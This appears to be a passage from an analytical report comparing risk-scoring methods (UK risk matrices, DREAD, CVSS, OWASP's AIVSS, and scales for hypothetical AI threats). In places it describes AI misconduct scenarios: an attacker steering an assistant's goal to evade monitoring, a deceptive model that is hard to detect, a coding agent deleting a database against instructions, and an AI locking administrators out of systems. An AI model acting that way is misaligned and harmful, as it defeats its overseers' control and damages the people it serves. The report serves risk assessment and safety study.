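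Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A likelihood of 5% to 25% is labelled "high" in the 2026 guide but "highly unlikely" in the 2025 yardstick. Both labels make sense, since a 10% chance is high for a catastrophe but low for most other things. But a minister who reads only the label could come away with either impression.

Small changes near the edge of a band can also look important. In 2025 the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the estimate rose slightly, for example from 0.9% to 1.1%, or almost twenty-five-fold, from 0.2% to nearly 5%.

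### Which AI threats get a score

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when Tech Monitor reported that ministers were accused of not knowing how to respond to it. The government now classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix is for acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response.

AI still affects the acute risks. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office announced seven new risks in 2026, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked these attacks to rapid advances in AI. Some of the new cyber scenarios could theoretically cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The matrix shows one position for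 each attack, so readers can't see how much of the likelihood comes from AI.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI and 25 other long-term risks, such as climate change. It contains no likelihood or impact scores for AI. The government says probabilistic assessment is less effective for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry covers biased decisions, job losses, misuse by criminals and a possible arms race. It also links AI to acute risks, noting for example that someone could use it to design a biological weapon. It does not discuss an AI system escaping human control.

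Loss-of-control scenarios are in a third document, a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would also include them. Answering as a Cabinet Office minister, he did not commit to including them and pointed to the department's register. None of the new risks that the government named in July is a loss-of-control scenario.

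| AI threat | Where the government covers it | Position on the public matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack made easier by AI | National Risk Register | Yes, as a cyber attack |
| Biological weapon designed with AI | Chronic Risks Analysis, with a link to the register's entry for such attacks | Yes, as an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Biased decisions, job losses, arms race | Chronic Risks Analysis | No |
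| AI system escaping human control | Separate AI risk register | No |

Leaving out the scores makes sense for job losses, which would build up over years rather than happen at one moment, but less sense for loss of control. An AI system that shut down a power grid against its operators' wishes would be a distinct event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In October the government announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but its public matrix does not include incidents of this kind.

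Such an event would still be hard to score. It isn't obvious whether the two-year period for malicious risks or the five-year period for other risks applies when an AI system acts against its operators without a human attacker. Any number would also risk false precision. But if loss of control is missing from a matrix that includes floods and pandemics, readers may assume that the government thinks the risk is negligible.

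### Cox's objections

If the government placed loss of control on the matrix, its position would not be useful unless the matrix ranked risks in roughly the right order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that matrices often fail to do this. Like most critics of matrices, he compared their results with quantitative risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

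Cox sets three conditions for a sensible risk matrix, as summarised by Krisper. Every threat at the top level should be a greater risk than every threat at the bottom level. A small change in likelihood or impact should never move a threat straight from bottom to top. Threats at the same level should be roughly equal risks. With evenly spaced bands and three levels, only one way of assigning levels to a 3×3 or 4×4 grid meets the conditions, and only two ways work for a 5×5 grid. Even these assignments can't fully reproduce the true order of the risks.

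One reason is poor resolution, meaning that the matrix can't rank many pairs of threats. If two threats are each equally likely to land in any of the 25 cells of a 5×5 grid, there is only a 32% chance that one is in a higher band on both scales and so is clearly the greater risk. In the other 68% of cases, they share a band on at least one scale, or one is more likely while the other is more severe. Which risk is greater may then depend on details that the bands hide. The matrix in the 2026 guide has more than 70 entries in its 25 cells, an average of about three per cell.

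Cox's second problem is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. On the register's scale, a 0.19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1 for likelihood, though the first is 1,900 times as great. This matters more for speculative threats than for floods, because serious people disagree by factors of a thousand about the chance of some AI catastrophes, and the bottom band can hide much of that disagreement.

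A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Consider two threats:

- Threat A has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people.
- Threat B has a 10% chance each year of killing 500 people.

The following bands are invented, but they are not unusual.

| Score | Likelihood per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.5% | Below 10 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 5% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | 100 to 1,000 |
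| 4 | 20% to 50% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above 10,000 |

Risk A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and risk B scores 3 × 3 = 9. With the thresholds in Krisper's example, A is low and B is medium. But A's expected deaths are 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year, while B's are 0.1 × 500 = 50. The matrix ranks A below B, although A's expected deaths are 20 times as high.

The register's likelihood bands would make this worse. Over the two years that officials use for malicious risks, A's chance is just under 0.2%, which scores 1, while B's is 19%, which scores 4. If the impact scores stay the same, B's lead grows, with a product of 12 against A's 5. The register plots the two scores without multiplying them, so this error arises only when someone else multiplies them.

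Someone could still reasonably put B first, perhaps because it is easier to prevent or because they distrust tiny probabilities, but the matrix puts B first because of where its designer happened to draw the bands.

Krisper gives a more ordinary example, in which a car leaks half a litre of oil each week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car scores 6 and the plane 4, though the plane leaks more. He puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200. But half a litre a week comes to only 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks nearly eight times as much, which makes his example stronger than he realises.

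### When the matrix is worse than guessing

Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, that is, when more likely threats tend to be less harmful. This is easiest to see with only two bands on each scale.

Suppose likelihood runs from 0% to 100% and impact from 0 to 100 units of harm, each split into two bands at 50. A threat is low if both numbers are below 50, high if both are above 50, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that the two numbers add up to 75 for every threat. A threat with a 40% chance of 35 units of harm is low, and its expected harm is 14 units. A threat with a 70% chance of 5 units is medium, but its expected harm is 3.5 units. A threat with a 10% chance of 65 units is also medium, with an expected harm of 6.5 units.

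Every threat rated low on the list has an expected harm of more than 12.5 units, and every threat rated medium has 12.5 or less. Someone who always deals with the medium threat in a pair first will therefore choose the smaller risk every time, while someone who tosses a coin will choose the larger risk half the time.

Lists of speculative threats often run roughly from common nuisances to rare disasters. A threat that was both frequent and catastrophic would already have happened, so it wouldn't be speculative. Threats that are both rare and mild rarely get onto a list because nobody bothers to write them down. The UK register formally excludes them, since a risk must have a substantial national impact to qualify.

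The correlation also appears within a single threat. The chance that an AI system kills at least a million people can't be greater than the chance that it kills at least 500, because killing a million people means killing at least 500. A rater who imagines a worse version of a threat should therefore give it an equal or lower likelihood. If raters imagine different versions, their scores will range from likely and mild to unlikely and severe.

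Multiplying the scores is particularly bad for a list like this. On a 5×5 grid, the products along the diagonal from the rare and severe corner to the common and mild corner are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The risk in the middle gets the highest score, which is why B scored higher than A.

Risk matrices cause the most trouble for people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but still worth worrying about. Someone who thinks one is likely within a few years would put it near the top of both the likelihood and impact scales, where even a crude matrix gives it a high rating.

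### How people read a matrix

Even a well-designed risk matrix is useless if its readers misunderstand it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues at the Winton Centre in Cambridge tested how well people understand risk matrices in two randomised online experiments, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). The 2,699 participants were representative of the UK population by age and sex. They answered questions about two hypothetical flood risks, A and B, using the National Risk Register's likelihood bands.

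In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. People in every group could read off basic facts, such as which risk was more likely, and the groups averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on 18 harder questions, which required comparing risks and remembering that the scales were not linear.

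| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Square matrix | 7.20 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the logarithmic matrix was significantly better than a paragraph of text, and only by about half a question. Most organisations use the standard matrix, which had no significant advantage.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the numbers on the scales. Half the participants saw the usual labels from 1 to 5. The others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each band is five times the last. Although Sutherland and colleagues had told everyone about the fivefold steps, the new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. The new labels made questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another easy, but the improvement remained large when the researchers left those questions out.

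The labels seem to have mattered much more than the grid. People who saw the matrix with growing cells, the new labels and the explanations printed on the axes averaged 11.05, the highest for any version of the matrix. People who saw only text, with the new labels and a separate key, averaged 10.91. Even the best group got almost 40% of the questions wrong.

Sutherland and colleagues recommend all three changes, and put the labels first because the evidence for them is strongest. The 2026 guide makes one of the changes, printing the percentage ranges beside the likelihood scores, but it still numbers the bands from 1 to 5. Participants who saw the new labels liked them about as much as the old ones, so unfamiliarity is a weak reason not to adopt them.

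There is a better reason to hesitate over numbering the register's impact scale, which is that the scale is only ordinal. In the experiment, the researchers defined each impact band as five times as bad as the last. Labelling two of the register's levels 125 and 625 would imply a definite ratio between them that doesn't exist. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers could make an imprecise assessment look precise, but they think vague words are worse. They cite intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

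The new labels would not fix the comparison between threats A and B either. A would score 1 × 625 and B would score 25 × 25, so the two would tie at 625 instead of ranking in the wrong order, but A's expected deaths would still be 20 times B's. Under any set of labels, a million deaths gets the same impact score as the lowest death toll in the top band.

The participants were mostly members of the public with no experience of risk matrices, whereas the register is for professionals. In the first experiment, the format made no difference to people who had used matrices before, although there were few of them. Each matrix also showed only one or two risks, so the experiments can't show how well people would read one with 70. A matrix that size may be harder to read, or it may work better than text, since 70 paragraphs are difficult to compare.

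### Whether to keep the matrix

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and argues that analysts should drop them and always prefer quantitative estimates. In his approach, experts give a plausible range for each input, such as how often an attack will succeed and how much it will cost. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to calculate the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. Managers compare the result with the losses they are willing to accept.

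Defenders of matrices usually say they work when there is too little data for any of this. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use a matrix to prompt thinking about what could happen and how they might respond. They also point out that most of the theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numbers on both scales, and that very little research covers less quantitative ones. A team that argues about which cell a threat belongs in may learn something even if it chooses the wrong one.

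Sparse data are a weaker reason to use a risk matrix than they seem. Suppose threat A would kill a million people, and raters can say only that its yearly chance is between one in a million and 1%. Its expected deaths are then between 1 and 10,000 a year, compared with 50 for threat B, so the calculation can't rank them. But it does show that A is the greater risk if its yearly chance is above one in 20,000, the point at which its expected deaths also equal 50.

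A single division has given the raters a specific question to argue about, without any extra data. Here it organises the discussion better than a matrix does, although that is supposed to be a strength of matrices. On the matrix with the invented bands, A doesn't overtake B until A's likelihood reaches 0.5%, which is a hundred times too high.

Krisper's case is weaker when the harms have no common unit. The calculation worked because both threats killed people. The register also covers environmental damage, public outrage and harm to international order, and officials could add these up only by deciding how many deaths each is equivalent to. The total would then reflect those decisions as much as the risks themselves. With a matrix, officials can call each harm "significant" without equating it to a number of deaths, though they still have to compare the harms roughly.

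Krisper makes a stronger case against risk matrices than for his quantitative alternative. He concedes that quantitative methods can also miss important factors, and that both kinds of method suffer when it takes years to learn whether an estimate was right. His group was developing a quantitative tool and planned to release it once there was enough evidence that it was correct, but that evidence may never be available for events that have never happened.

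How much the errors matter depends on what the matrix is for. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction". The government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. A hospital generator is useful in both a storm and a cyber attack, so it doesn't matter much which ranks higher. An AI developer that can work on only one of two threats has to rank them correctly, and it would do better to write down the probabilities and deaths than to multiply likelihood and impact scores.

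## Software security scores: DREAD, CVSS and AIVSS

Software companies constantly have to rank threats because they find more security flaws than they can fix at once. They have tried letting raters pick any number from 1 to 10 and having them choose from fixed lists of options, so their experience helps show whether better definitions would make scores for AI threats more reliable.

### Why Microsoft gave up DREAD

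DREAD began at Microsoft with Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team, according to *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a University of Wisconsin course chapter. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc then published it in a book. The name stands for five factors:

- Damage: how bad the effects of an attack would be
- Reproducibility: how reliably the attack works
- Exploitability: how easy the attack is to launch
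- Affected users: how many people it would harm
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find the flaw

The rater scores each factor from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and averages the five scores. Four high scores can keep the average high even if the fifth is low, whereas one low score can greatly reduce the RPN, which multiplies its scores.

LeBlanc later criticised this in a post on Microsoft's website. A well-known nuisance such as pop-up adverts might score 1 for damage and 10 for everything else. A flaw that is hard to find but causes the heat death of the universe would score 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. Both average 8.2, which LeBlanc calls "an obvious malfunction". He also admits he doesn't know the difference between a discoverability of 6 and 7.

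LeBlanc suggested rating each factor only high, medium or low. Damage, reproducibility and affected users give a severity from 1 to 5, with damage counting most. Exploitability and discoverability then add at most 4 points, giving a priority from 1 to 9. He thought this worked much better than averaging, but his two examples tie again. The pop-ups have a severity of 3 and gain 4 points, while the end of the universe has a severity of 5 and gains 2, so both have a priority of 7. Their severity scores differ, which is a good reason to publish those too.

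Shostack (2008), who was in charge of Microsoft's threat modelling at the time, also objected to the inputs. He wrote in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that DREAD seemed "to add numbers without defining their scales", which could make a risk assessment look algorithmic when it wasn't.

*The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains why Microsoft stopped using DREAD. A team might decide to fix every flaw that scored above 6.5. A flaw with a discoverability of 1 could score 5.5 one day, below the cut-off, and 7.3 the next if someone published the details and raised its discoverability to 10. Microsoft also had separate rules for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two systems repeatedly disagreed. The company switched to a "bug bar", which sets out in advance how serious each kind of flaw is and which ones a team must fix.

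Some teams kept DREAD but always gave discoverability a 10, or left it out. Both changes produce the same ranking, because adding the same number to every flaw's score doesn't change the order. They make sense if secrecy is a poor defence. LeBlanc similarly advised that teams should worry if a flaw is easy to find, but not be reassured if it seems hard to find.

### Discoverability and detectability

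Discoverability in DREAD depends on what an attacker can find, so it differs from detectability, which depends on what a defender will notice. The usual scales also run in opposite directions, since a 10 means "easy to find" for discoverability but "hard to notice" for detectability.

Discoverability can be high when detectability is low, and vice versa. Suppose someone posts a prompt online that makes a company's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. The flaw is now as discoverable as it can be, but whether the company notices the leaks still depends on whether it checks what the chatbot sends out.

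Discoverability mainly affects likelihood, because attackers can only use flaws they know about. Unlike poor detectability, high discoverability can also help the defender, since flaws that are easy for attackers to find are also easy for the company's own testers to find before release.

Discoverability hardly makes sense for the deceptive model from the start of the report, because the threat doesn't need an attacker to look for a flaw. A rater using DREAD might score detectability instead. If the rater also keeps DREAD's scale, a model that is very hard to catch would score 1 on that factor, which would lower its total even though being hard to catch makes it more dangerous.

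### CVSS replaces ratings with choices

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security organisation FIRST maintains, gives raters much less freedom. For the main score in version 3.1, a rater makes eight choices about a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use).

| Metric | What the evaluator decides | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
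| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How far the attacker can read data, alter it or interrupt the service | None, low, high |

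There are 2,592 possible combinations. Each choice has a fixed weight, and a published formula turns the weights into a score from 0.0 to 10.0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or above are critical.

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Its metrics describe how hard an attack is and what it would do to the system, but not whether anyone wants to carry it out or how much money the victims would lose. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 56% still used it in their risk assessments. They also cite critics who say the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

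Microsoft's Exploitability Index rated the likelihood of an exploit, meaning a working method of attack. The top rating meant that a reliable exploit was likely within 30 days (Microsoft, 2011). Anyone could check that prediction a month later, whereas no later event can show that a CVSS score of 7.5 was wrong. Microsoft also began rating its newest software separately from older versions, because a defence in Windows 7 made some flaws much harder to exploit than in Windows XP.

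### Whether evaluators make the same choices

Wunder and colleagues also tested whether the 196 users, who averaged 6.5 years' experience with CVSS, made the same choices. Each scored four real flaws from written descriptions. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced evaluators had told them that these often cause arguments. Agreement on the other metrics may therefore be better, although the flaws included some of the most common and dangerous types.

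Scope was the worst metric. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws that the researchers examined on this metric, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", even though the official answer was "changed" for two of the flaws and "unchanged" for the other three. A participant's answer therefore gave almost no information about the flaw.

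The results for user interaction suggest that a definition helps only if people know it. Two of the flaws were forms of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In one form, the victim must click a malicious link, and 76% of participants correctly chose "required". In the other, the code is already on the page and runs for everyone who opens it. The official examples count opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% chose "required".

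These differences can change what a company fixes first. For example, a simple cross-site scripting attack might work over the internet, need no account, and let the attacker read and alter a little data. The formula gives 5.4 (medium) if the attack is scored as requiring user interaction and leaving the scope unchanged, but 7.2 (high) if it is scored as requiring no interaction and changing the scope.

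More years of experience with CVSS did not make people more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Some may have worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" for the attack vector to force a low score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one repeated flaw. This makes CVSS look less consistent than it is, because each person had two chances to change. Of the 118 repeated scores, 67 stayed at the same level, 24 went down and 27 went up, so 43% changed. That is still a lot for people scoring the same flaw. The researchers had deliberately included two flaws that caused more disagreement the first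 time.

Wunder and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar results. In 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 people score flaws with an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the scores gave a different severity level from the one in the US government's vulnerability database. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues compared scores from 73 security experts and students. Computer science students without security training were the least accurate, but the experts' scores also varied widely.

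None of these studies had people score the same flaws with DREAD, so they can't show how much CVSS's fixed choices improve agreement. The choices probably help, because people who choose "network" mean roughly the same thing, unlike people who write 7. Most participants still found CVSS useful. One liked it "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. Dean Franklin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about FMEA.

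### AIVSS adds ten factors for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In March, Huang (2026) announced the current version in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP reasons that a flaw does more harm in a system that can act by itself. For instance, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if an agent can read the data and email it to a competitor.

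An assessor starts with a score from CVSS 4.0, which replaces the troublesome scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems. The assessor then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring software.

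| Factor | What it measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Range and power of the tools it can use | 0 |
| Language | Reliance on instructions in ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Use of information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different behaviour for identical inputs | 1 |
| Opacity | Lack of logs that explain its decisions | 1 |
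| Persistence | Memory that lasts between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Ability to switch roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Ability to change its own instructions, tools or code | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** |

Opacity is the factor closest to detectability, and it counts for only a tenth of the total. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

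The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor falls from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP gives the assistant's flaw a CVSS score of 2.1, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1. Its AIVSS score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 7.1, which raises its rating from low to high severity.

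Small disagreements could change this result. If an assessor gives autonomy a 0 instead of 0.5, the score falls to 6.7, which is medium. If the attack is only theoretical, the score is 4.7. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a severity level but to act on differences that cross a boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2. In the example, changing one factor by half a point moves the score by about 0.4, the same as the difference between those two scores.

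OWASP also rightly warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the steps between them are not equal. But the AIVSS formula subtracts, multiplies and adds CVSS scores, and OWASP gives no reason to think the steps between those are equal.

The formula also separates threats poorly. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores spread across all four levels from low to critical, but under AIVSS seven are critical and three are high. An attack that makes an agent shut down a city's water supply scores 9.2, while using a deepfake to extort a chief executive scores 9.3. OWASP would treat the two as equivalent because both are critical. Strong defences cap any score at 6.7, so a threat with strong defences against it can never rate above medium, however many people it could kill. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier behind this cap provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences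 work.

OWASP based the AIVSS scoring method on expert discussion and more than 1,000 public comments on an earlier version. It cites no test of whether different assessors give the same agent the same score, or whether agents with higher scores later cause more harm.

### Scoring a flaw that nobody can inspect

If two CVSS evaluators disagree about whether a known flaw requires the victim to click on something, they can run the attack and find out. People scoring a deceptive model have no such model to test, even if they agree on exactly what each scoring option means. Better definitions would keep them from answering different questions, which was a large part of the problem in the lung radiotherapy study, but the scorers still wouldn't know which answer is right.

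Definitions can also lead scorers to agree on a number without knowing whether it is right. Under AIVSS, everyone who follows the rules will give a purely theoretical flaw a threat multiplier of 0.5, although OWASP cites no evidence for that number.

CVSS fits some speculative threats badly. Its metrics describe what an attacker needs and can do, so they have no obvious values when a model causes harm without an attacker. AIVSS has the same problem because its formula starts with a CVSS score.

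The ten AIVSS factors are easier to reuse because they describe the agent, not the threat. A company can check today whether each of its agents acts without approval, keeps memories between sessions or can rewrite its own instructions. It can then see which agents would have the most freedom to do harm if a speculative threat turned out to be real, and restrict those first. It can do this without agreeing on how likely the threat is, which the factors don't measure.

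## Scales designed for hypothetical AI threats

CVSS and AIVSS both start with a flaw in an existing system. Researchers have also designed scales for AI threats that nobody has seen yet. Some grade the future state of the world, some the path from an AI system to a harm, and some only the harm.

### Likelihoods that are not probabilities

Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts to gather material for scenarios about advanced AI. They described possible futures along 14 dimensions, such as who develops the technology first and how fast it advances. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. They count 47 conditions in all but list only 46 in their results. For speed, the conditions range from a slow "takeoff" over decades to a fast one, in which an AI with roughly human abilities improves itself far beyond that level in minutes, hours or days.

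The researchers approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums about AI safety, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They suspect that fewer people finished the impact survey because its questions required more speculation and value judgements. For each condition, they averaged the answers into a score out of 100. A fast takeoff got 88 for impact and 45 for likelihood, while AI that seeks influence got 84 and 65.

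It isn't clear what the likelihood scores mean. In one version of the online form, *Instructions*, Kilian gave two different sets of percentages for nearly the same words.

| Option | Range in the introduction | Range above the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 91–100% |
| Likely | 60–80% | 61–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 41–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 11–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

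Someone who thought a condition had an 85% chance could correctly choose either "very likely" or "likely". The form described the project as "timeframe agnostic", so respondents had no fixed period to judge. It mistakenly gave "greater than 40 years" the same definition as "under 20 years", which was development before 2040. The published definitions correct this. Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" in reply to a comment on it, and said it was his first.

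The averages don't behave like probabilities either. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years and 43 to it taking longer. These add up to 151, although the periods overlap by only a few years. Respondents also gave 62 to misuse being the dominant risk from AI, 74 to failures and 61 to gradual damage to society, for a total of 197.

This is less of a problem than it appears, because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition separately and to treat the exercise as ranking. In his worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian describes the aim as a continuum of risk and likelihood, not a prediction. If the scores are only ranks, they show that respondents found 20 to 40 years more plausible than the alternatives.

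The researchers average the scores of two conditions to get a score for both together. This is a problem for likelihood, because two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than either is alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI about as capable as humans in every domain, has a likelihood score of 51, and a takeoff driven by competition has a score of 55. The pair gets 53, which is higher than AGI alone. If the scores were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of both would be 28%.

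The researchers then used a clustering program to sort 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores, and turned the groups into four scenarios. The most extreme, called Emergence, combines a fast takeoff (45), control by a single laboratory or government programme (38) and arrival within 20 years (42). Kilian and colleagues describe it as "somewhat unlikely". If the three scores are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that all three conditions hold is 7%. The conditions probably tend to occur together, so the chance should be higher, but it can't be above 38%, the lowest of the three scores. The scenario also includes an arms race and several other conditions, which can only lower the chance.

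Their impact scores are ambiguous because a low score can mean either a small effect or a beneficial one. International cooperation scored only 13, presumably because respondents expected it to make the world safer.

The survey can still generate scenarios for planners to discuss, and they can learn something from Emergence even if its likelihood is badly wrong. But Kilian and colleagues don't always treat the scores as ranks. Their conclusion says respondents ranked failures of goal alignment, meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, as "74 percent likely". Someone who reads only the conclusion is likely to take that for a forecast.

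### Bands and written assumptions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want to estimate absolute risk using a method that became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each sequence. For a nuclear power plant, for instance, they estimate the probability of the sequences that would damage the reactor's core.

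The method works well for machines whose parts fail at known rates. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, then calculate how often the grid will fail. Nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis.

Their assessors therefore begin with the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). They trace how these could lead to harm, first through the people and software around the system and then through society. They place the likelihood and severity of each risk in bands, which might each span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook automatically combines the estimates into a report card.

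Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that gains unauthorised access to sensitive information. The assessors work out in theory how the system could get in, and tests show which of those routes work. The assessors then reconcile the two kinds of evidence in one estimate.

In an invented example, the system is a hospital's AI assistant and the information is patient records. Testing finds one route that works, and the assessors judge that a serious leak has a 1% to 10% chance of happening within a year and would cost $1 million to $10 million. The expected loss is therefore between $10,000 and $1 million a year, a hundredfold range, because the probability and cost estimates each span a factor of ten.

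Even a range that wide could settle a decision. If a fix would prevent the leak and costs $5,000 a year, the hospital should buy it wherever the true value falls in that range. If the fix costs $200,000, the assessors need better evidence to decide whether it is worth buying.

The written assumptions are probably more useful than the bands. Suppose the assessors wrote down their assumption that the hospital would notice the leak within an hour, and a drill later shows that it takes three days. Anyone with the workbook can see which estimate is wrong and roughly why. If the assessors had written only "likelihood 4, impact 3", they would have to start again.

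There is much less evidence about the beginning and end of the path to a catastrophe than about the middle. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the middle, where an AI system interacts with its immediate surroundings, easier to analyse than what happens inside the model or how harm spreads through society. For example, a developer can test whether a model will misuse a password, but not whether a thousand such models would bring down a banking system.

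Breaking a risk into steps can also increase the uncertainty. If a path has four steps and an assessor puts the probability of each between 10% and 100%, multiplying them gives an overall probability between 0.01% and 100%. The assessor can still choose a narrower final band, but that choice depends on their judgement about how the steps fit together, so they should record that judgement in the workbook too.

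Wisakanto and colleagues note that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability it has. A failed attack is therefore usually weaker evidence than a successful one. For unforeseen dangers, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk. On a scale with tenfold bands, a buffer of one band multiplies the estimate by ten, so the choice of buffer could affect the estimate more than most of the tests.

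### Outcomes without likelihoods

An assessor can avoid these arguments about probability by grading only the outcome. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research do this for loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They use two scales, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a line of dominoes as it falls rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

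They sort events into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain | A coding system deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm | Human extinction |

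To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Eight of these were bounded, including pandemics, a war and failures of essential infrastructure, and four were strict.

Stix and colleagues convert each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

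score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, every 6.8 points represents a tenfold increase. A $1 million mistake scores 41, while the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71 despite costing 30,000 times as much. The logarithmic scale allows very different losses to fit on one graph, but a reader who treats the scores as ordinary percentages will badly misjudge the losses.

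They also use the same cost for severity and persistence, so each scenario's two scores are equal. They admit that severity and persistence can differ but consider them nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios. That may be true of those 12, but the scheme still has only one measurement for two scales. Suppose an AI program copies itself onto thousands of computers, does little damage and proves almost impossible to remove, while an AI error causes a $10 billion blackout that engineers end within hours. Ranking by cost puts the blackout higher on both scales, even though the program is far more persistent.

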